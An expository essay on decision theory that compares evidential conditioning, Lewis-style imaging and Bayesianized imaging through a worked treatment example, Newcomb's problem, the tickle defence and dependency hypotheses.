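# How to redistribute probability when an agent supposes an act: conditioning, imaging and intervention

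## What has to be decided when an act is supposed

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when it does not know what will follow from them. Most versions rank acts by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. To calculate this for an act it has not yet chosen, an agent has to suppose that it performs the act and set aside every possibility in which it does something else. It must then redistribute the probability of those possibilities among the rest so that the total is still one, and philosophers and statisticians disagree about how to do this. The choice of rule can change which act ranks highest. Some proposals for making an artificial agent indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed also depend on this choice.

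### Worlds, credences and the expected-utility formula

A decision problem involves variables, such as whether it rains and whether the agent carries an umbrella. A *world* assigns one value to every variable in the problem, so two yes-or-no variables make four worlds. In *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, the philosopher Franz Huber counts every combination of values as a world, including those that the laws of the system forbid. An agent who is sure of those laws, and that nobody interferes with the system, gives the forbidden combinations probability zero.

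The agent's *credence* in a world is the probability it gives that world before supposing any act. The credences of all the worlds add up to one, and the credence of a proposition such as "it rains" is the sum over the worlds in which it is true. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, combines these ingredients in the usual formula for the expected utility of an act x:

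EU(x) = Σ_y P_x(y) U(y)

Here y ranges over the possible outcomes, U(y) is the utility of outcome y, and P_x(y) is the probability that y would occur if the agent performed x. The agent multiplies each utility by the matching probability, adds the products, and chooses the act with the largest total. If performing the act is itself good or bad for the agent, the description of the outcome can include that.

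The formula uses P_x(y) instead of P(y) because the probability must depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He has treated the probability of passing as the same whatever he does, when studying raises it. Using P(y) in the formula would repeat his mistake. The agent supplies the utilities, and the rest is multiplication and addition, so what remains is to decide how the probability depends on the act.

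### A patient and a treatment

Suppose a patient has a symptom and can either take a treatment or go without. Let Z be whether a particular illness is causing the symptom ("well" means not having that illness), X whether she takes the treatment, and Y whether she recovers. Her credence that she is ill is 0.3. People with the illness usually take the treatment and people without it usually do not. She regards herself as typical, so her credence that she takes it is 0.9 if she is ill and 0.1 if she is well. The probability of recovery is 0.5 if ill and treated, 0.3 if ill and untreated, 0.95 if well and treated, and 0.9 if well and untreated.

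Three yes-or-no variables make eight worlds. A world's credence is the probability of its Z value, times the probability of its X value given Z, times the probability of its Y value given Z and X.

| Illness Z | Treatment X | Recovery Y | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ill | treated | recovers | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.135 |
| ill | treated | does not recover | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.135 |
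| ill | untreated | recovers | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.009 |
| ill | untreated | does not recover | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.021 |
| well | treated | recovers | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.0665 |
| well | treated | does not recover | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0035 |
| well | untreated | recovers | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.567 |
| well | untreated | does not recover | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.063 |

For simplicity, we assume that the patient cares only about recovery, with utility 1 if she recovers and 0 if she does not, and that the treatment is free and painless. The expected-utility formula then reduces to EU(x) = P_x(recovery), so her decision depends only on which act gives recovery the higher probability.

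Among the ill, the recovery rate is 20 percentage points higher for treated patients than for untreated ones, and among the well it is 5 points higher. But the people who take the treatment are mostly ill, and the ill recover less often than the well whether or not they take it. How much weight the patient should give this depends on how she redistributes the probability of the act she is not supposing.

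### Excluded worlds and the limits of the axioms

When the patient supposes that she takes the treatment, the four worlds in which she goes untreated are *excluded worlds*, meaning worlds in which the agent does not perform the supposed act. Their credences sum to 0.009 + 0.021 + 0.567 + 0.063 = 0.66, and this probability has to move to the four treated worlds, which have a total credence of 0.34. When she supposes that she goes untreated, the 0.34 has to move from the treated worlds to the untreated ones. A *redistribution rule* is a convention that fixes which remaining worlds receive the probability of the excluded ones, and in what shares.

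The axioms of probability do not settle how an agent should redistribute probability when it supposes an act. They require that every probability lie between zero and one, that a logical truth have probability one, and that the probability of one or other of two incompatible things happening be the sum of their separate probabilities. These requirements constrain a single assignment of probabilities, but they do not link the assignment an agent has before supposing an act to the one it should use afterwards. Any four non-negative numbers that sum to one, assigned to the treated worlds, would satisfy them.

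The axioms allow a wide range of probabilities for recovery, even if we add the modest condition that no remaining world may lose credence. In the table, the treated worlds with recovery have a credence of 0.2015. If all of the 0.66 from the untreated worlds went to treated worlds without recovery, the probability of recovery under treatment would stay at 0.2015. If it all went to treated worlds with recovery, the probability would rise to 0.8615. For going untreated, the range is 0.576 to 0.916. The two ranges overlap between 0.576 and 0.8615, so the patient cannot tell which act is better until she adopts a rule.

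The obvious candidate for P_x(y) is the conditional probability P(y | x). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard definition of conditional probability as a ratio, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). The claim that P_x(y) should equal P(y | x) in a formula for choosing acts is a claim about rational choice, and it doesn't follow from this definition. Some people who accept every axiom of probability dispute it.

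With a rule that derives the new probabilities from the old ones, perhaps with the help of other knowledge, an agent doesn't have to write down a separate set of probabilities for every combination of acts. Pearl (1994) points out in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* that nothing follows about the probabilities for doing acts A and B together from one list of probabilities for A and another for B. Without a rule, the agent would have to specify every combination in advance, and ten acts that it can freely combine already give 1,024 of them.

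### Reading a barometer and setting one

A barometer illustrates the case for treating acts differently from observations. Pearl compares a report that someone has observed the barometer to read x with a report that someone has intervened and set it to read x. An agent who responds to each report by conditioning on "the barometer reads x" will end up with the same beliefs, because the proposition is the same. But the beliefs should differ, because a low reading is a reason to expect a storm unless somebody produced it by pushing the needle down.

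Pearl concludes more generally that an agent's credences over all the worlds, together with Bayes' rule, determine how it should revise them after any observation, but the credences alone don't determine how it should revise them for an action. The credences describe how things go when the usual mechanisms are running. Atmospheric pressure normally moves the needle, so the needle's position is informative about pressure and therefore about storms, but if someone pushes the needle, its position no longer indicates the pressure.

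The correlation between reading and storm doesn't always disappear when a person sets the dial, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* makes clear. If an experimenter sets the dial by consulting a randomising device, the reading is independent of the pressure, and low readings no longer go with storms. If the experimenter first checks the pressure and then chooses to set the dial to match, low readings go with storms as reliably as ever, even though the choice was free and the dial still has no influence on the weather. So we have to ask what the act depended on, as well as whether somebody performed it. The same question arises for the patient. Taking the treatment is her own act, but in her own credences it is also evidence that she is ill, since ill people take the treatment far more often than well people do.

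An agent can keep using ordinary conditioning by adding a variable to its description of the worlds for squeezing or heating the barometer, and conditioning on that variable instead of on the reading. Pearl notes that influence diagrams, a graphical tool from applied decision analysis, in effect do this. He objects that the analyst then has to foresee every possible manipulation and give each one its own variable. Someone diagnosing a faulty circuit, for example, would need a variable for every component that anyone might replace. Pearl would rather derive the effect of an action from knowledge of how the system works.

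### Evidential and causal decision theory

In evidential decision theory, P_x(y) is the conditional probability P(y | x), so the agent redistributes the excluded probability exactly as it would on learning that it had performed x. An act is then worth choosing to the extent that it would be good news to learn that the agent had performed it.

According to causal decision theory, P_x(y) should reflect what the act would bring about, and a mere correlation between act and outcome should not affect it. An act is then worth choosing to the extent that it promotes good outcomes, even if performing it would be evidence of bad ones.

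The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two qualities auspiciousness and efficacy. It traces the distinction to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 defined a separate kind of expected utility for each. Studying for an exam has both qualities, so it is the better choice under either theory. Lowering a barometer's needle with one's thumb has no effect on storms, whatever one thinks it is a sign of. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, writes the two theories as the same weighted sum of utilities with a different probability in each, which fairly shows how narrow the formal disagreement is.

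Evidential decision theory specifies its own redistribution rule, which is conditioning. Causal decision theory must make "would bring about" precise, and two candidates for doing so are imaging, which moves the probability of each excluded world only to the remaining worlds nearest to it, and intervention, which replaces the mechanism that normally determines the act. The choice between imaging and intervention is partly independent of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that some of the cases critics have raised against causal decision theory are problems for theories of subjunctive supposition, which describe how to reason about what would be so if something else were so. If he is right, a causal decision theorist can respond to those cases by changing the rule of supposition and keeping the theory of choice.

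### Causal graphs

A causal graph records which variables influence which. It has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another where the first is a direct cause of the second, meaning a cause whose influence does not pass through any other variable in the graph. The graphs used here contain no loops. If an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a *parent* of B. If following arrows forwards leads from A to B, through any number of other variables, then A is an *ancestor* of B and B is a *descendant* of A. In the barometer example, arrows run from pressure to the reading and from pressure to the storm. The absence of an arrow between the reading and the storm matters just as much, because it means that neither directly causes the other.

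The non-descendants of an act are the *unaffected variables*, the ones that the act does not influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts every variable as a descendant of itself, for convenience, while Huber defines the *non-descendants* of X as the variables other than X that do not have X as an ancestor. Under both conventions, X is not one of its own non-descendants.

In the treatment example, one arrow runs from illness to treatment, because being ill makes the patient more likely to take it. Another runs from illness to recovery, and a third from treatment to recovery. Recovery therefore has two parents, and treatment affects recovery but not illness. The example also assumes that no hidden factor influences any two of the three variables. Statisticians often encounter this structure. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, introduce it with a job-training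 programme, where motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol.

The graph adds the direction of causation, which the table of credences lacks. One can produce the same eight numbers in a different order by starting with a credence of 0.34 that the patient takes the treatment, then giving her a probability of illness of about 0.79 if she takes it and about 0.05 if she does not, and keeping the four recovery probabilities unchanged. Read as a causal story, this version has an arrow from treatment to illness, meaning that the treatment makes people ill. A patient who believed it would agree with ours about the credence of every world and might well choose differently. As Wang and colleagues write, conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those that suffice for studying associations. Here the assumption is that the arrow runs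 from illness to treatment, so the patient's decision about the treatment cannot change whether she is ill.

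## Conditioning on the act: the evidential rule

Richard Jeffrey gave the classic statement of evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). On his theory, an agent supposes an act by *conditioning* on it. The agent removes the worlds where it doesn't perform the act and shares their probability among the remaining worlds in proportion to their existing credences. Equivalently, it divides each remaining world's credence by the total credence of those worlds.

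When the patient supposes that she takes the treatment, she keeps the four treated worlds and divides each of their credences by 0.34. The two treated worlds in which she recovers go from 0.135 and 0.0665 to about 0.397 and 0.196, so the probability of recovery given treatment is 0.593. When she supposes that she goes untreated, she keeps the untreated worlds and divides by 0.66. The two untreated worlds in which she recovers go from 0.009 and 0.567 to about 0.014 and 0.859, so the probability of recovery given no treatment is 0.873. These probabilities are also the expected utilities of the two acts, so under the evidential rule she should refuse the treatment.

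This is an odd result for a free and painless treatment that helps both the ill and the well. It arises because the rule changes the probability that she is ill. Her initial credence in illness is 0.3, but it rises to 0.794 if she supposes treatment and falls to 0.045 if she supposes none. When she supposes treatment, 0.66 of probability leaves the untreated worlds, 0.63 of it from worlds in which she is well. About 79 per cent of that 0.66 goes to treated worlds in which she is ill, because they already hold 0.27 of the 0.34 on treated worlds. So about 0.50 moves from worlds in which she is well to worlds in which she is ill, and less than 0.01 moves the other way. Treatment would have come out ahead if the probability of illness, whatever its value, had been the same for both acts.

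Pearl objects to conditioning on the act because of results like this one. He argues that under this rule patients would avoid the doctor to make it less probable that they were seriously ill, and doctors would recommend a drug to men and to women but not to a patient whose gender they did not know. The rule produces a similar reversal for our patient. It favours treatment by 0.5 to 0.3 if a test shows that she is ill, and by 0.95 to 0.9 if it shows that she is well, but it favours no treatment if she is not tested.

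### The case for conditioning

The patient needed only her eight credences to apply the rule, and she would have got the same two numbers whether illness leads to treatment or treatment to illness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey valued not having to rely on causal information. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also counts this in the rule's favour, since probabilistic independence has an exact definition and philosophers still argue about what causation is. Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy.

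Conditioning also corrects the mistake of the student who decided not to study for his exam. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives a numerical version of the case. If the student studies, passing is worth 1 and failing is worth −8. If he doesn't, passing is worth 5 and failing is worth −2. Not studying is therefore better whether he passes or fails. But if the probability of passing is 0.9 given studying and 0.2 given not studying, then studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6. The chapter presents this ability to handle states that depend probabilistically on the act as Jeffrey's improvement on Leonard Savage's earlier theory.

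A further argument starts from what it means for an act to be desirable. Jeffrey gives utilities to propositions of every kind, including propositions about what the agent does. The utility of a proposition A is the average utility of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each of them is given A:

U(A) = Σ_i U(A and S_i) P(S_i | A)

Here the S_i are any set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. If A is an act, the right-hand side is its evidential expected utility. An evidential decision theorist can therefore say that rational agents choose the most desirable act available, while a causal decision theorist has to say that they sometimes choose a less desirable act over a more desirable one. According to the textbook, the evidential position is more plausible at first sight. I give this argument less weight than the others, because "desirable"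 here means welcome as news, and the two sides disagree about whether an agent should choose acts for their news value.

Finally, conditioning is the standard rule for learning. It preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two remaining worlds. The treated world in which the patient is ill and recovers is about twice as probable as the one in which she is well and recovers, both before and after she conditions on treatment. This makes sense for learning, because finding out that she is in one of the treated worlds gives her no new reason to favour one of them over another. If she woke with no memory of the past week and read in her notes that she had taken the treatment, she would be right to conclude that she was probably ill.

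Supposing something does not always work like learning it, though. The textbook illustrates this with the hypothesis that Germany built nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this hypothesis to what we already believe, including that Hitler never used such weapons, we infer that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. But if we ask what would have happened if Germany had built them, Hitler would probably have used them. Philosophers call the first kind of supposition *indicative* and the second *subjunctive*. Conditioning is a rule for indicative supposition, and causal decision theorists think that an agent choosing an act needs the subjunctive kind.

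### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the two theories disagree is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about people who take one box and about people who take both, and that the agent's utility is the number of dollars it gets. Conditioning on each act gives:

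EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

Conditioning moves probability between worlds here much as it did in the patient's case. Suppose the agent initially thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. It then has a credence of 0.495 in the world where it takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. When the agent supposes that it takes one box, 99 per cent of that credence moves to the world where it takes one box and finds the million, although nothing it does now can put money in the box.

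A causal decision theorist keeps the probability of the million the same for both acts. If that probability is p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so the agent doesn't need to know how accurate the predictor is.

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Nearly everyone who took one box received a million, and nearly everyone who took both received a thousand. The agent wants only money, can choose which group to join, and has no reason to expect the predictor to be less accurate about it than about the others.

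Causal decision theorists reply that the two groups faced different boxes. As the textbook points out, people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. For nearly all of the one-boxers, the million was already in the box, so they took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes the forecast, since the disposition would affect what goes into the box. The remaining dispute is over what to do once the predictor has filled it.

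I think the best argument for two-boxing involves an imagined friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to have as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, so it seems the agent should follow it. An evidential decision theorist has to reject the advice, even though he knows a better-informed friend would give it.

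The evidential rule may even require an agent to pay to avoid information. Suppose the predictor will reveal the contents of the boxes unless the agent pays $100,000. An agent who sees the contents will take both boxes, since the choice is no longer evidence about what is inside. If the predictor foresees this as reliably as before, seeing the contents has an expected value of $11,000, while paying and then taking one box has an expected value of $890,000. Brian Skyrms noted in 1982 that evidential decision theory recommends paying in such cases. David Lewis regarded such choices as an irrational policy of "managing the news", in which an agent acts to get good news about matters it cannot control. I think this fairly describes what the agent is paying for, but it doesn't remove the disagreement, because an agent who pays can still expect to end up much richer than one who refuses.

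More realistic cases have the same structure. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who reason alike decide separately whether to confess. If both confess, each gets five years. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. Confessing gives each prisoner a shorter sentence whatever the other does. But if a prisoner is 80 per cent confident that the other will make the same choice, the expected sentence is 4 years given that the prisoner confesses and 2.4 years given that the prisoner stays silent, so an evidential decision theorist stays silent.

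### When the agent already knows its inclination

Medical cases like the patient's seem to be a stronger objection to evidential decision theory than Newcomb's problem, since few people want to refuse a useful treatment because taking it would be a bad sign. In the standard example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so conditioning seems to favour giving up a harmless pleasure.

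Ellery Eells replied in the early 1980s that a reflective agent's credences would not contain this correlation. If the gene leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, an agent that feels the desire already has evidence that it carries the gene. Smoking adds no further evidence, so conditioning on smoking no longer raises the probability of cancer, and the agent can smoke. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the noticeable urge, or tickle, to smoke.

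The reply works for the patient if we add an urge to take the treatment. Suppose that 11 in 12 ill people and 1 in 12 well people feel the urge, and that 98 per cent of those who feel it take the treatment, as do 2 per cent of those who don't. Suppose also that the urge has no other influence on treatment or recovery. The overall rates are the same as before, with 90 per cent of the ill and 10 per cent of the well taking the treatment, but the patient now knows whether she has the urge.

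| What the patient knows | Illness, given treatment | Illness, given no treatment | Recovery, given treatment | Recovery, given no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the urge | 0.794 | 0.045 | 0.593 | 0.873 |
| She feels the urge | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.579 | 0.405 |
| She does not feel the urge | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.933 | 0.878 |

Once she knows whether she has the urge, the probability of illness is the same for both acts, and conditioning favours treatment either way. She is still applying the evidential rule, but to better-informed credences. The same reasoning can lead an evidential decision theorist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, if the predictor relies only on inclinations that the theorist can detect by introspection.

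The defence works only if the agent knows the inclination and the inclination accounts for the whole correlation between the act and the state it is evidence about. Lewis and John Pollock object that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, or do not choose according to them, and that a theory of rational choice should yield the right choice for these agents too. Paul Horwich adds that an agent may know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce its choice. Such an agent can still learn something new from its choice.

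In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which even perfect knowledge of the agent's inclination does not remove the correlation between act and forecast. The predictor bases the forecast on both the inclination and whether the agent will follow through with it. Among people who all feel inclined to take one box, those who do so will usually find the million, and those who change their minds will usually find nothing. If the forecast is still 99 per cent accurate within that group, the expected utilities are again 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. Jeffrey later proposed conditioning on having decided on an option and then asking whether carrying it out still looks best. This proposal has the same weakness. It leads to two-boxing when the forecast depends only on the decision, but the correlation returns if the predictor can also foresee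 when the agent will fail to act on that decision.

Extra knowledge can also create a correlation. Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, imagines a planet where two separate genetic conditions each make people short. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other to lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short but not which condition he has. He dislikes smoking, and smoking doesn't cause cancer there. If he abstains, that is some evidence that he lacks the smoking condition, which makes it more likely that the cancer condition explains his height. Conditioning can therefore give him a reason to smoke. That reason would disappear if he didn't know his height, or if he also knew of an urge through which the smoking condition had all its influence on whether he smokes.

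Vassend regards the tickle defence as a way of imitating causal reasoning, because the agent in effect conditions on a *confounder*, a variable that makes the act and the outcome correlate even though the act doesn't influence the outcome. This is partly unfair, because an agent that conditions on everything it knows doesn't need a causal graph to pick out the urge. But its knowledge may not include the right variable, and Muggsy's case shows that some of what it knows can mislead it by the causal theorist's standards. The defence therefore protects evidential decision theory against many realistic medical counterexamples, but it doesn't show that evidential and causal decision theory always agree.

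### Acts with credence zero

In the treatment example, a patient who felt the urge had a 2 per cent chance of going against it. If everyone who felt the urge took the treatment, a patient who felt it and knew this would have credence zero in going untreated, and she could not evaluate that act by conditioning. P(y | x) is defined as a ratio with P(x) as its denominator, so it is undefined when P(x) is zero. All of the probability is then in the excluded worlds, and it cannot be shared among the remaining worlds in proportion to their credences, because those are all zero.

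A very small credence in an act causes no such trouble, because the rule uses only the proportions among the remaining worlds. If the original patient took the treatment with probability 0.0009 when ill and 0.0001 when well, instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of illness given treatment would still be 0.794. If both small probabilities were 0.0001, it would be 0.3. Each answer stays the same as the two probabilities shrink towards zero in a fixed ratio, but different ratios give different answers, so no single limit can fill the gap at zero. An agent could avoid zeros by always keeping a little credence in every act, but its evaluation of the act would then depend on how it spread that credence over the worlds.

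The gap matters because deliberation can make an agent certain of what it will do. An agent that becomes sure it will take one box can no longer calculate what taking two would be worth, so it can't check that it has chosen well. Isaac Levi holds that an agent shouldn't have any credences about its own acts while it is deliberating, which would leave the evidential rule with no probability to divide by. James Joyce replies that it may have them, and that an agent who regards itself as free need not match them to its earlier evidence about what it will do. Joyce also points out that this dispute matters less for causal decision theory, which can evaluate an act without assigning it a probability.

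## Moving probability to the nearest worlds: imaging

In 1976 David Lewis described *imaging*, a rule that works even for an act that the agent is certain it will not perform. The agent moves the probability of each excluded world to the nearest remaining world, meaning the one most similar to that excluded world, rather than pooling the probability of all the excluded worlds.

### One nearest world

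To apply the rule, the agent needs a *selection function*, which picks out the nearest world for each starting world and each supposition. In the notation of *About Updating* (2013), n(w, A) is the nearest world to w in which A is true. If A is already true in w, then n(w, A) is w itself, so no remaining world loses probability. The new probability of a world is the sum of the old probabilities of all the worlds for which it is the nearest:

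P_A(w) = Σ P(w'), over every w' for which n(w', A) = w

In Newcomb's problem, we can describe a world by the agent's choice and the contents of the opaque box. With the same predictor and initial credences as before, the two worlds with a correct forecast have credence 0.495 each, and the two with a wrong forecast have 0.005 each. Let the nearest world where the agent chooses differently be the one with the same box contents. When the agent supposes that it takes one box, the 0.495 on "both boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty", and the 0.005 on "both boxes, million" moves to "one box, million". The probability that the box contains the million is then 0.5, and it is also 0.5 when the agent supposes that it takes both boxes. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of $500,000, and two-boxing $501,000.

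Imaging also works when the agent has become sure it will take one box, a case where conditioning on taking both boxes gives no answer. The agent's credences are now 0.99 for finding the million and 0.01 for finding nothing. Imaging on taking both boxes moves each probability to the two-boxing world with the same contents, so two-boxing has an expected payoff of $991,000, against $990,000 for one-boxing.

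Lewis thought that conditioning and imaging each make the smallest possible change, but in different senses. Conditioning preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining worlds, which imaging does not. Before imaging, the one-boxing world with the million was 99 times as probable as the one without it, and afterwards they are equally probable. But imaging moves each world's probability only to the most similar world where the agent performs the supposed act, whereas conditioning moves most of the probability of an empty box to worlds with a full one.

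On Robert Stalnaker's account, "if A were so, C would be so" is true in a world when C is true in the nearest world where A is true. Günther (2018) explains in *Learning, Conditionals, Causation* that the probability of such a conditional equals the probability of C after imaging on A. Gibbard and Harper's causal decision theory therefore uses imaging, because it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if the agent performed the act, the outcome would follow".

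### Changing the act and nothing else

Imaging depends on which worlds count as near, and Pearl complains that it leaves the selection function almost unconstrained. One simple measure of distance is the number of variables on which two worlds differ. By this measure, the treated world nearest to an untreated one has the same illness and recovery status.

When the patient supposes treatment under this measure, she adds the 0.009 on "ill, untreated, recovers" to the 0.135 on "ill, treated, recovers", making 0.144. She adds the 0.567 on "well, untreated, recovers" to the 0.0665 on its treated counterpart, making 0.6335. The probability of recovery is then 0.7775. When she supposes no treatment, she moves probability from the treated worlds to the untreated ones, but she adds the same four numbers and gets 0.7775 again. This is also her credence in recovery before she supposes anything. She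 is therefore indifferent between taking the treatment and going without it, even though it is free and helps both the ill and the well.

The measure is wrong because it counts a change in recovery as a loss of similarity even when the treatment would cause it. This amounts to assuming that the treatment does nothing. The same measure handles the barometer example correctly because nothing else there depends on the position of the needle.

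Pearl calls this the "delta" rule. A version of it appears in STRIPS, an early automated planner in which a programmer lists the facts each action adds or removes and all other facts stay the same. A later planner, BURIDAN, represents each action as a probabilistic mixture of elementary actions that each follow the rule. A programmer could make the rule work for the patient by specifying that treatment leads to recovery with probability 0.5 in ill people and 0.95 in well people. The probability of recovery under treatment would then be 0.815. But the programmer would have to specify the effects of every act by hand, a burden similar to the one Pearl objects to in influence diagrams.

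For the patient, a better measure of nearness is whether two worlds agree on what the act does not influence, namely whether she is ill. An ill untreated world is then equally near to two treated worlds, one in which she recovers and one in which she does not, and Lewis's 1976 rule cannot handle this tie.

### Several nearest worlds

Several worlds are often tied for nearest. If a fair coin stays in someone's pocket, a world where it is tossed and lands heads seems no nearer than one where it is tossed and lands tails. Cantwell (2012), in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, regards the assumption that there is always exactly one nearest world as a fundamental problem for Gibbard and Harper.

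Their formula gives wrong results when several worlds tie for nearest. Suppose a coin lands heads in some of the nearest worlds and tails in others. On Lewis's account of conditionals, "if the coin were flipped, it would land heads" is then false, and so is "it would land tails", though "it would land heads or tails" is true. The probabilities of the separate outcomes therefore no longer add up to the probability that one of them happens. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. An agent who takes the bet is certain to lose $99 or $100, but "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false in every world. The formula therefore multiplies each loss by zero and assigns taking the bet the same value as declining it.

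The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors generalised imaging so that an excluded world's probability can go to several worlds. Let F(w | w') be the share of the probability of w' that goes to w. The shares from each world add up to one, and only worlds where A is true receive anything. Then:

P_A(w) = Σ_w' P(w') F(w | w')

If the heads and tails worlds get half each, the bet has an expected value of -$99.50. Lewis's original rule is the case where one world receives a share of 1.

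How imaging divides probability among the nearest worlds can matter as much as which worlds count as nearest. Suppose the patient counts worlds with the same illness status as nearest and divides the probability equally among them. When she supposes treatment, the 0.63 probability of being well and untreated splits into 0.315 for recovery and 0.315 for no recovery, although 95 per cent of well people who take the treatment recover. The probability of recovery is then 0.5315 with treatment and 0.746 without it, so she again refuses the treatment.

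James Joyce's version sets the shares by the agent's credences. Pearl gives the formula as follows, with the backslash marking imaging where a vertical bar would mark conditioning:

P(w \ x) = Σ_w' P(w') P(w | S_x(w'))

Here S_x(w') is the set of worlds nearest to w' in which the agent performs x. The agent conditions on that set, but only to divide up the probability coming from w'. Joyce calls this *Bayesianized imaging*.

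For the patient, imaging splits the 0.03 on the ill untreated worlds equally between the two ill treated worlds, because their credences are equal. Each gains 0.015 and ends with 0.15. The 0.63 on the well untreated worlds moves to the two well treated worlds in the ratio 95 to 5. The one with recovery rises from 0.0665 to 0.665, and the one without rises from 0.0035 to 0.035. Recovery under treatment therefore has a probability of 0.15 + 0.665 = 0.815. Moving probability from the treated worlds to the untreated ones in the same way gives a recovery probability of 0.72 without treatment. Intervening on the treatment in the causal graph would give the same two numbers.

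| Rule | Recovery, if treated | Recovery, if untreated | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.593 | 0.873 | no treatment |
| Imaging, same illness and same recovery (delta rule) | 0.7775 | 0.7775 | neither |
| Imaging, same illness, equal shares | 0.5315 | 0.746 | no treatment |
| Bayesianized imaging, same illness | 0.815 | 0.72 | treatment |

Conditioning is a special case of Bayesianized imaging. If the patient counted every treated world as equally near to every untreated one, she would divide each untreated world's probability over all the treated worlds in proportion to her credences in them, and would get 0.593. An evidential decision theorist therefore behaves like a causal decision theorist who sees no differences in nearness between worlds.

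Joyce's version loses part of imaging's advantage in handling acts with credence zero. A patient who is certain that she will take the treatment gives zero credence to the untreated worlds, so her credences can't determine their shares, and P(w | S_x(w')) is undefined for those worlds. Gärdenfors's version still works for her if the shares come from something other than her credences, such as the known chance of recovery in untreated people.

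### Dependency hypotheses and tendencies

Lewis's own causal decision theory, which he published in 1981, does not mention nearness. It uses *dependency hypotheses*. Each of these is a complete claim about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. Exactly one is true in each world, and the agent's choice has no influence on which one it is. The agent finds the value of an act under each hypothesis by conditioning, and then weights the results by its credences in the hypotheses:

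U(A) = Σ_K C(K) V(A and K)

Here C is credence and V is the average utility of the worlds where A and K are both true, weighted by credence. The patient considers two hypotheses, being ill and being well, each with its own pair of recovery rates. Treatment is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.815, and going without is worth 0.72.

Lewis's formula agrees with Bayesianized imaging because, as *Letters from Long Ago* (Rabinowicz 2009) shows, it amounts to a form of imaging. It moves the probability of each world to the worlds where the agent performs A and the same dependency hypothesis is true, in proportion to the agent's credences in those worlds.

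Howard Sobel's theory fits the same scheme but takes the shares from *tendencies*, the chances that hold in a world of one thing or another happening if the agent were to perform A. Lewis thought the two theories hardly differed, since an agent normally matches its credences to the chances it knows about. Rabinowicz disputed this in 1982, and he and Lewis exchanged letters about it.

Lewis's formula and Sobel's theory can give different answers when an agent has news from the future. In Lewis's example, a man can spend all his money on armour before a battle, and a source he has excellent reason to trust has told him that he will survive. The source hasn't said whether he will have bought the armour. Rabinowicz gives survival a value of 100 and poverty −10, with a chance of survival of 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without. The news makes no difference on Sobel's theory with ordinary chances, so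 buying is worth about 57 and not buying about 33. Buying is worth 90 and not buying 100 on Lewis's formula, because the man survives in every world that has any credence. Lewis refused to apply his formula to such cases. He wrote that there were excellent reasons on both sides and that he had no idea which choice was rational.

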